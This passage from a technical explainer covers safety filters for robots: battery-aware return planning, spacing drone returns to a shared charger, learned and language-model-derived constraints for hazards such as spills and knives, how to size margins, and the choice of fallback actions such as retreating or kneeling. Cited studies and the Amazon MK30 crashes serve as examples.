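where E is the energy left in the robot's budget, L the length of the path to the charger, v the return speed and P(v) the power the robot uses at that speed. As h approaches zero, a target point starts to move along the path towards the charger, and the robot has to follow it.

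In an unknown building, the path planner keeps generating new routes home. The robot switches to a new route only if it still has enough energy to follow that route. Otherwise it keeps the old route and extends it to its current position. Once the robot has started back, the route no longer changes.

Fouad and colleagues compared this with fixed thresholds of 30%, 50% and 60% in three simulated mazes, each 30 m across. The robot had an energy budget of 12 kJ, and they ran each case 50 times in each maze.

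- At a return speed of 0.5 m/s, the barrier function let the robot explore 5% more area than the 50% threshold and 20% more than the 60% threshold, neither of which ever exceeded the budget. The 30% threshold covered more area than the barrier function but exceeded the budget in numerous runs.
- At 0.1 m/s, the 30% threshold covered a median of 268 m², against 204 m² for the barrier function. However, robots with fixed thresholds exceeded their budget in most runs, and far more often than robots with the barrier function.

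The return speed matters so much because the robot's 20 W payload draws power however slowly the robot drives. In the simulations' power model, driving straight takes about 88 J per metre at 0.5 m/s and 247 J per metre at 0.1 m/s. A 30% threshold is therefore enough for 41 m of travel at the higher speed and 15 m at the lower one. A designer who reduces the return speed for safety around people also has to raise the battery floor.

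Robots using the barrier function reached the charger with almost none of their energy budget left, which Fouad and colleagues count as full use of the energy. A real rover with a 7 kJ budget did the same in a set of corridors. The budget therefore has to be smaller than what the battery can deliver, or any error will strand the robot short of the charger.

The method assumes that obstacles don't move and that the power model is known. It tolerates some error in the power model. If the robot uses more power than expected, the target point moves faster and the robot speeds up, which at low speeds reduces the energy it uses per metre. Fouad and colleagues derive a limit on this error. With their simulation's figures and a return speed of 0.5 m/s, the limit is about 7 W, or 17% above the predicted power. Beyond that, the robot can't keep up with the target point at any steady speed. A rover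 that drives from a smooth corridor onto carpet or gravel could plausibly exceed the limit.

### Accepting a plan only if the charger stays within reach

Another approach is to simulate the return before each step of the task. *Eclares* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter called eware that does this for a drone surveying an area. Eware is a backup filter, so it checks whether a fallback still works, in this case the flight to the charger.

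Every two seconds, eware plans the next two seconds of the survey followed by a ten-second flight back to the charger. It simulates the whole plan with a detailed model of the drone and its battery. If the energy would run out before the drone reaches the charger, the drone keeps to its previous plan, which already ends at the charger.

In simulation, the drone returned with about 3% of its charge left, while the same drone without the filter kept surveying until it crashed. The team had set the minimum charge at 0%. The 3% remained because the filter checks only every two seconds, and more frequent checks would reduce it. A designer who wants a reserve therefore has to set one explicitly.

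After adjusting for update rates, eware needs about 13 times as much computing time as an earlier barrier method, but that method uses a much simpler model of the robot and battery. Each check took an average of about 30 ms of the two seconds available.

The paper leaves wind and other disturbances to future work, although wind is the most likely reason a real return would take longer than planned. The return-flight equations also omit obstacles, so in a building the filter would need a return path like the ones KrisshnaKumar and colleagues compute.

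The method extends to other resources that a robot uses up and can renew. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that estimates its position from camera images. Its position error grows as it flies and shrinks near known landmarks, so the drone can treat the growing error like a draining battery and a landmark like a charger.

### Several drones and one charger

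If four identical drones take off together, they all reach their own battery floors and head home at about the same time. If there is only one charger, three of them have to wait in the air with nearly empty batteries. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) lists remedies from earlier work, such as routing robots past chargers, choosing the chargers' locations carefully and limiting how often robots charge.

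Naveed, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *meSch*, space out the returns instead. Their software ranks the drones by remaining flight time and compares each of the others with the one that has the least. The drone in place k, counting from zero, must have more flight time left than

T_return + T_check + k · T_gap

where T_return is the time to reach the charger, T_check the time between checks and T_gap the time each drone needs at the charger plus a buffer. If any drone fails the test, the one with the least flight time goes home at once.

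The simulations used 18 s for the return, 1 s between checks and a 15 s gap between drones. With four identical drones, the last in the ranking needs more than 64 s of remaining flight time: 18 s for the return, 1 s for the check and 45 s for three gaps. When their remaining flight time drops to 64 s, the first drone leaves. The limit for the other three is 49 s, so the second drone leaves 15 s later. The third leaves when 34 s remain. The first drone loses some flying time in this round, but after recharging the drones are already spaced out.

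Once the spacing is right, eware checks that every drone has enough energy to continue. A comparison with four drones demonstrates why meSch needs both parts:

| Method | Visits to the charger | Times drones arrived together | Energy floor violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| eware alone | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Spacing alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| meSch | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Two older methods also avoided both problems, but one uses a simplified model of the drone's motion and the other requires the drones to take off at different times.

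The charger can also move, for example on a rover whose position the drones know only approximately. The software then calculates an ellipse that should contain the rover with 95% probability, and each drone must arrive with enough energy to reach the farthest point of it. In simulations, 40 drones returned with about 8% of their charge, compared with 3% when the charger stayed still. The team proves that the floor holds at all times, but there is a 5% chance that the rover is outside the ellipse, so the proof cannot cover every landing.

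The team also flew three real drones with a fixed charger, and two with a rover. The drones flew indoors, where 17 motion-capture cameras tracked their positions. Calculation and communication took about 0.6 s, within the 1.5 s between checks.

The most restrictive assumption is that recharging takes no time, which is nearly true of a quick battery swap but not of charging by cable. The drones the team built can hover for 15 minutes. If a swap takes one minute, the rule allows at most 12 such drones to share a charger. If charging takes half an hour, even two drones fail the test at take-off, because the second would need more than 30 minutes of flight time.

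One computer does all the scheduling, and Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the drones could lose their spacing if it fails. The schedule still works if a drone is lost, but adding one during the mission might make it impossible. Each drone should therefore keep its own battery floor on board and have a place to land that does not depend on the charger being free.

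## Hazards that are hard to write as a formula

Battery floors and the rules for clearance, joint speed and contact force all compare a measured number with a limit, but some harms have no obvious number to measure. Suppose the warehouse robot's arm now works in a kitchen. It could spill an open bag of sweets, topple a stack of bowls, carry a knife past somebody's face or put a hot pan on a plastic tray, all without touching anything it isn't supposed to touch.

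The bag and the stack are hard to describe with a formula because of their physics. The camera can't see where the sweets lie inside the bag, and an equation for how a soft bag folds in a gripper would be extremely difficult to write. The knife and the pan move in ordinary ways but are dangerous because of what they are. If the arm held a sponge instead of the knife, the same path would be harmless.

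A designer should still look for a cautious formula first. When a cup of water accelerates sideways at a steady rate a, the water at its wall rises by R·a/g, where R is the cup's radius and g is 9.81 m/s². A cup with a 4 cm radius, filled to 2 cm below the rim, therefore spills above about 4.9 m/s². A sudden start can make the water rise roughly twice as far, so limiting an upright cup's sideways acceleration to 2.4 m/s² should prevent most spills.

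Simulation can extend this approach to cases where friction and mass are unknown. The warehouse robot's dropped-load rule assumed a friction coefficient of 0.5. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) instead simulate a planned movement once with the most likely values of friction and mass. Their software finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its torque limit, then simulates only those moments again for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction.

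Each moment's score is the average share of the available grip or torque in use, weighted by how likely each combination is. This average can hide bad cases. If the box slips in 10% of cases and uses 30% of the available grip in the rest, the score is only 0.37, so the designer has to set a low tolerance. The team tested the method only in simulation, on two arms handing over a box.

When neither a formula nor a simulator can define a hazard, the designer can learn the boundary from examples or use a vision-language model to identify the constraint.

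### Learning the boundary from examples

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a shield to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They call the shield a *latent safety filter*.

It starts with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. Another part of the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. The team trained the model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of spills.

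A classifier then replaces a hand-written failure set. The team labelled the images in which sweets had visibly spilled and trained a small network to output a score ℓ(z) that is negative for those images and positive for the others.

A shield that intervenes only after sweets appear on the table is too late, so the team also computed the reachability value V, which turns negative once the robot can no longer prevent a failure. The calculation is the same as for walls and wind, except that it uses the world model's predictions instead of equations of motion. It also doesn't account for worst-case disturbances, so V reflects the outcome the model predicts rather than the worst that could happen.

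The latent state for the Skittles task has almost 100,000 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the team approximated V with reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error. They also trained a second network to choose evasive actions. The trial and error took place only in the world model's predictions, so it caused no further spills. On the robot, the shield checks a proposed action 15 times a second and switches to the evasive one unless V stays above 0.3.

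Computing V can reveal a coming failure before the classifier detects it. In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over, though it could touch, push and tilt them. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected nothing until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, a red block fell in 36% without the filter and 20% with it, and the arm completed the task in all the others.

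For the Skittles, the team trained a deliberately bad controller on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the shield and in 4 of 15 with it. It lost a single sweet in three of those four runs and 24% of the bag in the fourth. The shield did not hinder a well-trained controller, which lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

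The filter also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, although the team had trained it only on red ones. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new bags well enough but the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. An assessor could easily miss this weakness, because a stiffer bag looks like a minor change.

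### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Gaps in the training data can make a world model too cautious or too optimistic. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the data for a simulated car, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates the more dangerous error, excessive optimism. The training data contained no examples of a car entering a forbidden zone. The model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe place outside it, so a shield that relies on this prediction lets the car drive in.

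Their remedy is to count unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, each from a different starting point. The networks tend to agree where data were plentiful and disagree where data were scarce, so their disagreement u measures how unfamiliar an action is. The failure score becomes

min { ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive constant. The reachability computation then steers the robot away from known failures and from states it has no data about.

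To set ε for their experiment, the team used 30 recorded runs kept out of training. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of its steps stayed below, then set ε to the third-highest of these 30 levels. If future runs resemble the recorded ones, there is at least a 90% chance that disagreement in a new run stays within ε for at least 90% of its steps. This guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of real hazards the filter misses.

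In the experiment, the robot played Jenga, pulling a block out of a tower and placing it on top. The training data contained 720 runs, of which 90 were failures. The team then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the older latent filter and in 8% with the new one. The new filter also intervened more than twice as often.

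A replay of failed actions can't measure whether the robot still gets its job done. A simulated task, in which the arm plucks the middle block from a stack of three, gives a better idea of the cost:

| Controller | Shield | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by trial and error | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Older latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | Unfamiliar counts as unsafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
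| Trained on demonstrations | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | Older latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | Unfamiliar counts as unsafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With the second controller, the older filter made results worse overall. The newer filter prevented most failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

In Seo and colleagues' system, the robot halts and asks for help as a last resort if even the evasive action leads to too much disagreement. In the Jenga task, it kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene differed more from the training data.

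More caution about unfamiliar scenes won't fix every gap. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. Bags with sealed and loose openings might be such a pair. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares predicted latent states with those inferred from later observations and adjusts its caution based on the difference. This should help with errors that build up gradually, but probably less with a tower that collapses without warning.

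### Having a model name the constraint

Teaching a robot about knife hazards from examples is awkward because someone would have to stage accidents. Language models already contain knowledge about such hazards. Adding a warning to the robot's instruction is the simplest way to use that knowledge, but Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, found that written constraints can have little effect on the movements a vision-language-action model generates. Something outside that model therefore has to enforce the constraints.

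*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose constraints from a fixed set. The software builds a labelled 3D map of the scene, then prompts the model with what the robot is holding and what is nearby. The model returns unsafe spatial relationships, objects that require caution, and whether the gripper may rotate. If the robot is holding a cup of water near a laptop, the constraints keep the cup upright, forbid moving it over the laptop and require caution around the laptop, but the robot may carry a dry sponge over it.

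The remaining steps use ordinary geometry. To forbid "above the laptop", the software copies the laptop's 3D points to a height outside the robot's reach, fits a smooth shape around both sets of points and uses that shape in a control barrier function. "Caution" lowers the rate at which the arm may approach the boundary. A designer could use one of the menu's 12 spatial relationships to keep a hot pan from passing over plastic, but would need to add an entry to restrict which way a knife's blade points.

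*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to collision avoidance, using a system called AEGIS. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and names the single object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply its 3D points. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points and another around the gripper, and a barrier function keeps the two apart. The correction takes about 0.4 ms per step, and the robot's model doesn't need to be retrained.

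Hu and colleagues also built SafeLIBERO, the benchmark on which Wilkinson and colleagues later tested their shield. It takes 16 simulated tasks from an existing benchmark and makes two versions of each, one with an obstacle close to the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each of these 32 scenarios has 50 episodes with objects in random positions, for a total of 1,600. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the robot can knock over the obstacle and the run can still count as a success.

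When the shield could correct both the position and the angle of the gripper, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose partly because the unshielded robot often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. In the suite of longer tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Like Römer and colleagues, Hu and colleagues observed that corrections pushed the arm into positions that were rare in training.

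Correcting the movement while the controller is still generating it can reduce this problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) does this for controllers that plan ten actions at once by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. After each round of noise removal, the software predicts the gripper's path and makes the smallest change that avoids a collision. The next round adapts the rest of the plan to that change.

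They report 82.8% of episodes without a collision and 81.6% task success, against 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS when the shield corrects only position. On the longer tasks, success was 76.8% against 43.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their software took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find its obstacle by vision. But even with exact positions, the robot collided in 17% of episodes, so better vision alone would not remove the remaining collisions.

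### Reading the target from the controller's attention

AEGIS identifies the obstacle only once, at the start of an episode, because the vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. If the obstacle then moves, the ellipsoid stays where it was. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* avoids the slow model by taking information from the robot's own controller.

Vision-language-action models contain many *attention heads*, components that weight parts of the image according to their relevance to the next action. The researchers recorded every head during four episodes, found a few that consistently gave most weight to the object the robot was about to approach, and picked the best one. At each step, the filter scores each object by adding up this head's attention to it over recent frames and dividing by its area in the image, so that larger objects don't score higher just because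 of their size. The filter treats the object with the highest score as the target and all others as obstacles. If the gap between the two highest scores is too small, it treats every object as an obstacle.

Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms. The whole filter takes 49 ms, which barely fits the 50 ms between control steps.

The researchers added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. They compared their filter with one that gets the obstacle's true position at the start and never updates it, as a stand-in for AEGIS. These are averages over the four task suites:

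| Obstacle | Shield | Episodes with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 82% | 56% |
| | Position fixed at the start | 21% | 70% |
| | Attention | 27% | 69% |
| Moving | None | 76% | 69% |
| | Position fixed at the start | 71% | 64% |
| | Attention | 27% | 69% |

With a moving obstacle, the fixed position is almost useless, while the attention filter performs as well as it does with a still one. The filter is weakest on the suite of longer tasks. With a still obstacle in its path, the arm collided in 39.5% of those episodes when using the filter, compared with 14% when using the fixed position.

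### Wrong objects and missing hazards

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the vision system identifies the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. If the vision-language model picks out the milk carton when a wine glass is also in the way, the barrier function keeps the gripper away from the carton but doesn't stop it from breaking the glass. The software also discards the farthest 20% of the 3D points to remove stray readings, which can cut off real parts of the obstacle. Both AEGIS and the attention filter protect only the gripper, so the elbow may still hit something.

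The attention filter also depends on the controller to identify the target, even though the shield is supposed to catch the controller's mistakes. If the controller confidently reaches for the wrong object, the filter removes that object from the list of obstacles. The researchers found that attention to the correct target early in an episode was a good predictor of success, so they suggest that better controllers will make better filters. This also implies that the filter is least reliable when the controller has not identified the correct target, which is when the robot most needs it.

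SafeLIBERO measures safety by counting collisions, so it can't test for hazards like the knife or the hot pan. A robot that carries a full cup over a laptop, or a blade a few centimetres from somebody's eye, gets a perfect safety score if it doesn't hit anything. Tabbara and colleagues go a little further by training a single latent filter that takes the constraint as a written sentence. The filter reduced violations in picking, wiping and stacking tests, but it generalized only partly to constraints it hadn't been trained on.

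*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, rightly describes latent filters as empirical safeguards that lack strict guarantees. They are still worth including, since the bad Skittles controller spilled in most of its runs without one, but their lack of guarantees is a reason to keep a simple geometric envelope underneath. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a pouring robot built this way. Its language model can only request an action, such as pouring into the cup on the right. Separate software uses a fixed template to turn the request into a movement, then executes it only after checking the arm's limits and possible collisions. Brunke and colleagues likewise enforce limits on collisions and self-collisions alongside the constraints from the language model.

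This works only if the learned part can add restrictions but not remove them. Attention may determine which box is the target, but it must never remove a person from the list of obstacles. A latent filter's evasive actions need the same geometric checks as the controller's actions.

Some of these hazards also have simpler solutions. A lid prevents most spills, and a sheath makes a knife much less dangerous to carry. A temperature sensor and a short list of permitted surfaces would let designers write the hot pan rule as an ordinary predicate. If the robot can't tell what it is holding, it should follow the rules for a knife.

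## Choosing margins, fallback actions and priorities

The warehouse robot's table of constraints added 0.1 m to a stopping distance, 3° to a joint's travel and 10% of capacity to a battery floor. Those margins were round numbers, and a designer has to justify the ones used on a real robot. The table also didn't specify what the robot does when the shield rejects an action, or which constraint takes priority when two conflict.

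### What a margin has to cover

At 1.2 m/s, the shelf constraint d ≥ v²/4 + 0.1 m requires 0.46 m of clearance, but a loaded robot needs 0.92 m. It travels 0.24 m during its 0.2 s reaction time and another 0.48 m while braking at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², and its box sticks out 0.20 m in front of the base. With only 0.46 m of clearance, the box would hit the shelf at 1.17 m/s.

None of these effects belongs in the margin. The designer knows how large each one is and can put it in the formula. The margin covers the uncertainty that remains, as in this illustration:

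| Source | Worst case | Extra distance at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | The scanner reads 3 cm too far | 3.0 cm |
| Delay | The reaction takes 0.25 s instead of 0.20 s | 6.0 cm |
| Model error | The brakes deliver 1.3 m/s² instead of 1.5 | 7.4 cm |
| Change in load | The box sits 3 cm further forward | 3.0 cm |
| Total | | 19.4 cm |

At 0.3 m/s the same four worst cases add up to 8 cm, because the effects of delay and weak brakes shrink as the robot slows. A designer who computes the margin at each speed can therefore let the robot dock closer than a fixed 19 cm margin would allow.

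### Adding worst cases or accepting a probability

The total of 19.4 cm assumes that all four things go wrong at once. If the errors are independent, this rarely happens. Suppose each one follows a bell curve and each worst case is three standard deviations from the mean. The combined error at three standard deviations is then the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(3.0² + 6.0² + 7.4² + 3.0²) = 10.4 cm

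A margin of 10.4 cm is too small in about one stop in 740, so a robot that brakes at the last permitted moment 500 times a day would touch a shelf on about half of all days. A margin of 16.5 cm lowers the rate to one stop in a million, or once in five and a half years for this robot, and is still smaller than the plain sum. An accepted probability is only meaningful if the designer states whether it applies to each stop, each hour or the robot's whole life.

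The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and either assumption may be wrong. Heavy boxes tend to be big, so weak braking and a long overhang may occur together. If they always do, their 7.4 and 3.0 cm add up in full, and the margin has to grow from 10.4 to 12.4 cm. The bell curve is uncertain because nobody has measured a million stops to check how often the rare errors occur. Wet floors need their own braking figure, or a rule that keeps the robot off them, because the curve for dry floors doesn't cover them.

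The choice of margin should depend on the harm that exceeding it would cause. If the robot overshoots its margin by 1 cm, it touches the shelf at about 0.17 m/s, which most shelves will withstand, so a margin based on probability is reasonable there. The protective separation distance for people is a plain sum of its terms, and designers should keep it that way.

### Two drones that switched off in the air

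Both methods assume a limit on sensor error. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Oregon because their software had registered a landing while they were still high in the air.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the first drone had dropped its package at a dummy house and was starting to land when it cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). The second did the same at 183 feet (56 m). The false readings came from lidar, which estimates height by bouncing laser light off the ground.

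Accounts differ on the role of rain. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that a software update had made the lidar more prone to error in rain. DroneDJ (2025) adds that the update raised the sensors' sensitivity. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of weather. With or without rain, the software update led to a wrong altitude reading, which caused the motors to stop.

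The previous model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in on landing. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers. Engineers removed the switches from the MK30, possibly because it drops packages from about 13 feet (4 m), whereas the MK27 was meant to land in customers' gardens. But the MK30 still has to land at its base, so one reason for having the switches remains.

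Amazon called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 is safer than its predecessors and meets federal requirements. Amazon has a point, since nobody tested an MK30 with squat switches, and those can jam. But its remedy supports the critics, because the company now uses "multiple sensor inputs" so that a false reading cannot cause a crash, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*.

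Voting helps only if the sensors fail for different reasons. If each of three sensors falsely registers a landing once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others, two will do so together on about three flights in a million. A switch and a laser share fewer causes of failure than three identical lidars, which could all fail on the same flight if they run the same faulty update.

A drone that fails to register a landing leaves its propellers turning on the pad for a few more seconds, while one that registers a landing at 66 m shuts down its motors and is lost. The system should therefore require more evidence that the predicate "has landed" is true before it permits a shutdown than before it permits, say, a log entry.

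### Three predicates and four fallbacks

A simulated experiment on battery recycling suggests that the margin and the fallback deserve at least as much effort as the predicate, where designers tend to put most of theirs.

A robot moving metal near a charged battery can cause a short circuit if the metal comes close to both terminals at once, but being near only one is harmless. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) put a shield around a vision-language-action model for this hazard and varied the predicate, the margin and the fallback separately. They ran each condition 192 times from the same random starts.

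The shield forecasts the next three control steps and applies one of three rules. The *conjunctive* rule rejects an action that would bring the object close to both terminals. The *two-site keep-out* rule rejects an action that would bring it close to either terminal. The *composite* rule rejects an action that would bring it within a wide margin of both terminals or within a narrower margin of either one. The team counted a run as hazardous if the object came within 20 mm of both terminals.

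In the main test, the terminals were 50 mm apart and lay in the path along which the arm carried its object. When the shield responded by retreating, the predicates gave these results:

| Predicate | Margin | Task success | Runs with the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Conjunctive | 20 mm | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Two-site keep-out | 10 mm | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Composite | 20 mm for both, 10 mm for each | 43.2% | 1.0% |

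The hazard rates differ by a single run because an object that gets close to both terminals first gets close to one of them, so a wide enough margin around each catches the same runs. But at a shared margin of 5 mm, the two-site rule left the hazard in 8.0% of runs and the conjunctive rule in 31.2%, which is no better than having no shield. Testing only that margin would have led to the wrong conclusion.

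Testing a few margins may not be enough. With the terminals 38 mm apart, the composite rule at first completed 2.4 percentage points more tasks than the two-site rule, which the team had tested only at margins of 5 and 10 mm. When the team also tested margins between those two, the difference fell to 1.6 points, well within what chance could produce.

The fallback made a much larger difference. These are the results for the conjunctive rule with its 20 mm margin:

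| Fallback | What the arm does | Task success | Runs with the hazard | Steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | Cancels the commanded movement | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | Moves away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | Makes the smallest correction the shield can find | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | Tries a list of alternatives, those closest to the command first | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

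Holding reduced the number of successful runs by two thirds and was no safer than retreating. Judging by the last column, this may be because an arm that holds still is in the same place at the next step, so the controller probably proposes much the same movement and the shield rejects it again. Retreating moves the arm, so the controller can approach from somewhere else.

Small corrections, by contrast, keep as much of the commanded movement as possible, so the object stays close to the boundary, where any forecast error becomes a hazard. Their success rates were higher than retreat's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The common advice to change the controller's action as little as possible is sound when the shield's model is exact, but these results cast doubt on it for a shield like this one, which looked only three steps ahead and assumed that the object would not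 rotate.

However, the team tested all four fallbacks at the same margins instead of giving each its own, which is the weakness it exposed in the comparison of predicates. A small correction needs a wider margin than a retreat because it leaves the object at the edge of the margin. In a later test with random battery positions and a composite margin of 30 mm, the hazard occurred in only 2.6% of runs with sampled search, compared with 0.5% with retreat. Sampled search completed 74.5% of tasks and retreat completed 70.3%. That test was easier, with the hazard occurring in 11.5% of unshielded runs, so it doesn't settle the comparison. The result for holding is more secure, since a wider margin would only make the arm hold more often.

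The fallbacks ranked similarly with a second controller, which carried a bowl. Retreat reduced the hazard from 9.4% to between 3.1% and 6.2%, depending on the predicate, while the other three fallbacks left it at 9.4%. The team had reused the first controller's margins and concluded that a new payload needs new ones.

### Errors that all point the same way

Cao and colleagues also gave the shield wrong measurements, to see how much error a margin could absorb. They drew an error at random for each run and kept it fixed, as a badly calibrated camera would. With the two-site rule and retreat, the results were:

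| Typical error | Runs with the hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| 10 mm in each terminal's position, independently | 7.3% |
| 20 mm in each terminal's position, independently | 9.4% |
| 10 mm in the size of the object | 12.0% |

The error in size did more harm than independent errors twice as large. Independent errors are most dangerous when they make both terminals seem farther away than they are, which happens in about a quarter of runs. An object that seems too small makes both distances look too long at once, which happens in half of runs. The gap between the last two rows is only five runs out of 192, and it shrinks to one with the composite rule. At equal sizes of 10 mm, the two-site difference is nine runs. A designer setting the margin should therefore add shared errors in full and use the root sum of squares only for independent ones.

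A contact sensor could not replace the distance measurement. In a separate set of tests, two thirds of the hazardous events involved no contact. A contact monitor rejected 9.7% of actions in those tests without lowering the hazard rate, and it turned 17 successful runs into failures and two failures into successes.

All of these figures come from simulation. Grocery items stood in for the metal, and the hazard was defined by distance alone, without an electrical model. The shield received exact positions from the simulator, apart from the added errors. The team had to raise the terminals into the arm's path because the arm carried its object safely over them at bench height. The percentages won't transfer to a recycling plant, but the reasons holding and small corrections did badly should still apply there.

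### When stopping is the wrong fallback

The recycling arm could at least hold still without hurting anyone. Some machines can't.

A drone falls if its motors stop, so PX4's guide warns operators about the kill switch, which cuts all motors at once. The motors restart if the operator reverses the switch within five seconds, but a drone at 60 m hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds. Hovering is safer for a while, but it drains the battery.

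Landing also needs information that the drone may have lost. When PX4 loses its position estimate during an automatic flight, it first tries to return, which requires a valid global position and home position. If it can't, it tries to land, which requires only a local position estimate. If that isn't possible either, it descends without any position estimate. Designers of other machines can also order fallbacks so that each needs less information than the one before, because a fallback can't work if it depends on the sensor whose failure triggered it.

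A balancing humanoid falls over when it loses power. If it topples like a rigid pole 1.7 m tall, its head hits the floor, or a person, at about 7 m/s. In September 2026, Agility Robotics launched a humanoid meant to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner, and *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026) reports that it crouches when people come dangerously close.

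Kneeling is a good fallback because a kneeling robot can lose power with far less danger than a standing one. But kneeling takes time. If a robot needs 1.5 s to kneel, a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m before it finishes, so the robot has to start while the person is at least 2.4 m away, plus the space it takes up on its knees.

If an arm has trapped a hand against a table, it keeps pressing on the hand when it stops and locks its brakes. ISO/TS 15066 gives the stiffness of a hand as 75 N/mm, so a force of 280 N compresses the tissue by 3.7 mm, and backing off by about 4 mm removes the force. The safest direction is usually back the way the arm came, because that space was free a moment ago. Cutting the power may leave the hand trapped until somebody releases the brakes manually.

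A single emergency stop is too crude to cover every situation. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorization triggers the correct response. For each exit state, an assessor should check whether the robot can stay there without power and whether it can get there from every state in which the shield relies on that exit state.

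### Where standards for legged robots stand

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. It excludes robots in homes and public places, as well as robots whose speed and direction an operator controls. A second part will cover workplace installation. For service robots, ISO had a new edition of ISO 13482 in its final approval phase, to replace the 2014 edition.

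One international standard for legged robots exists. *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (李, 2026) reported its publication on 1 September. Le Fil Robotique still listed legged locomotion among the unpublished texts three weeks later, probably because it summarised an older guide. The standard sets out tests of how well a robot handles stairs, slopes and obstacles. Designers can use the results to decide where a robot may walk, but the tests measure performance and do not set safety limits.

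China has gone further with its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), an interview in the Beijing Daily. They also require the robot to update its body state at least 200 times a second and to compute whole-body movements within 20 ms, which helps to bound the delay that a margin must allow for. The speed limit doesn't restrict how fast a robot falls, and in a fall the head of the 1.7 m robot would move about fourteen times as fast as the limit.

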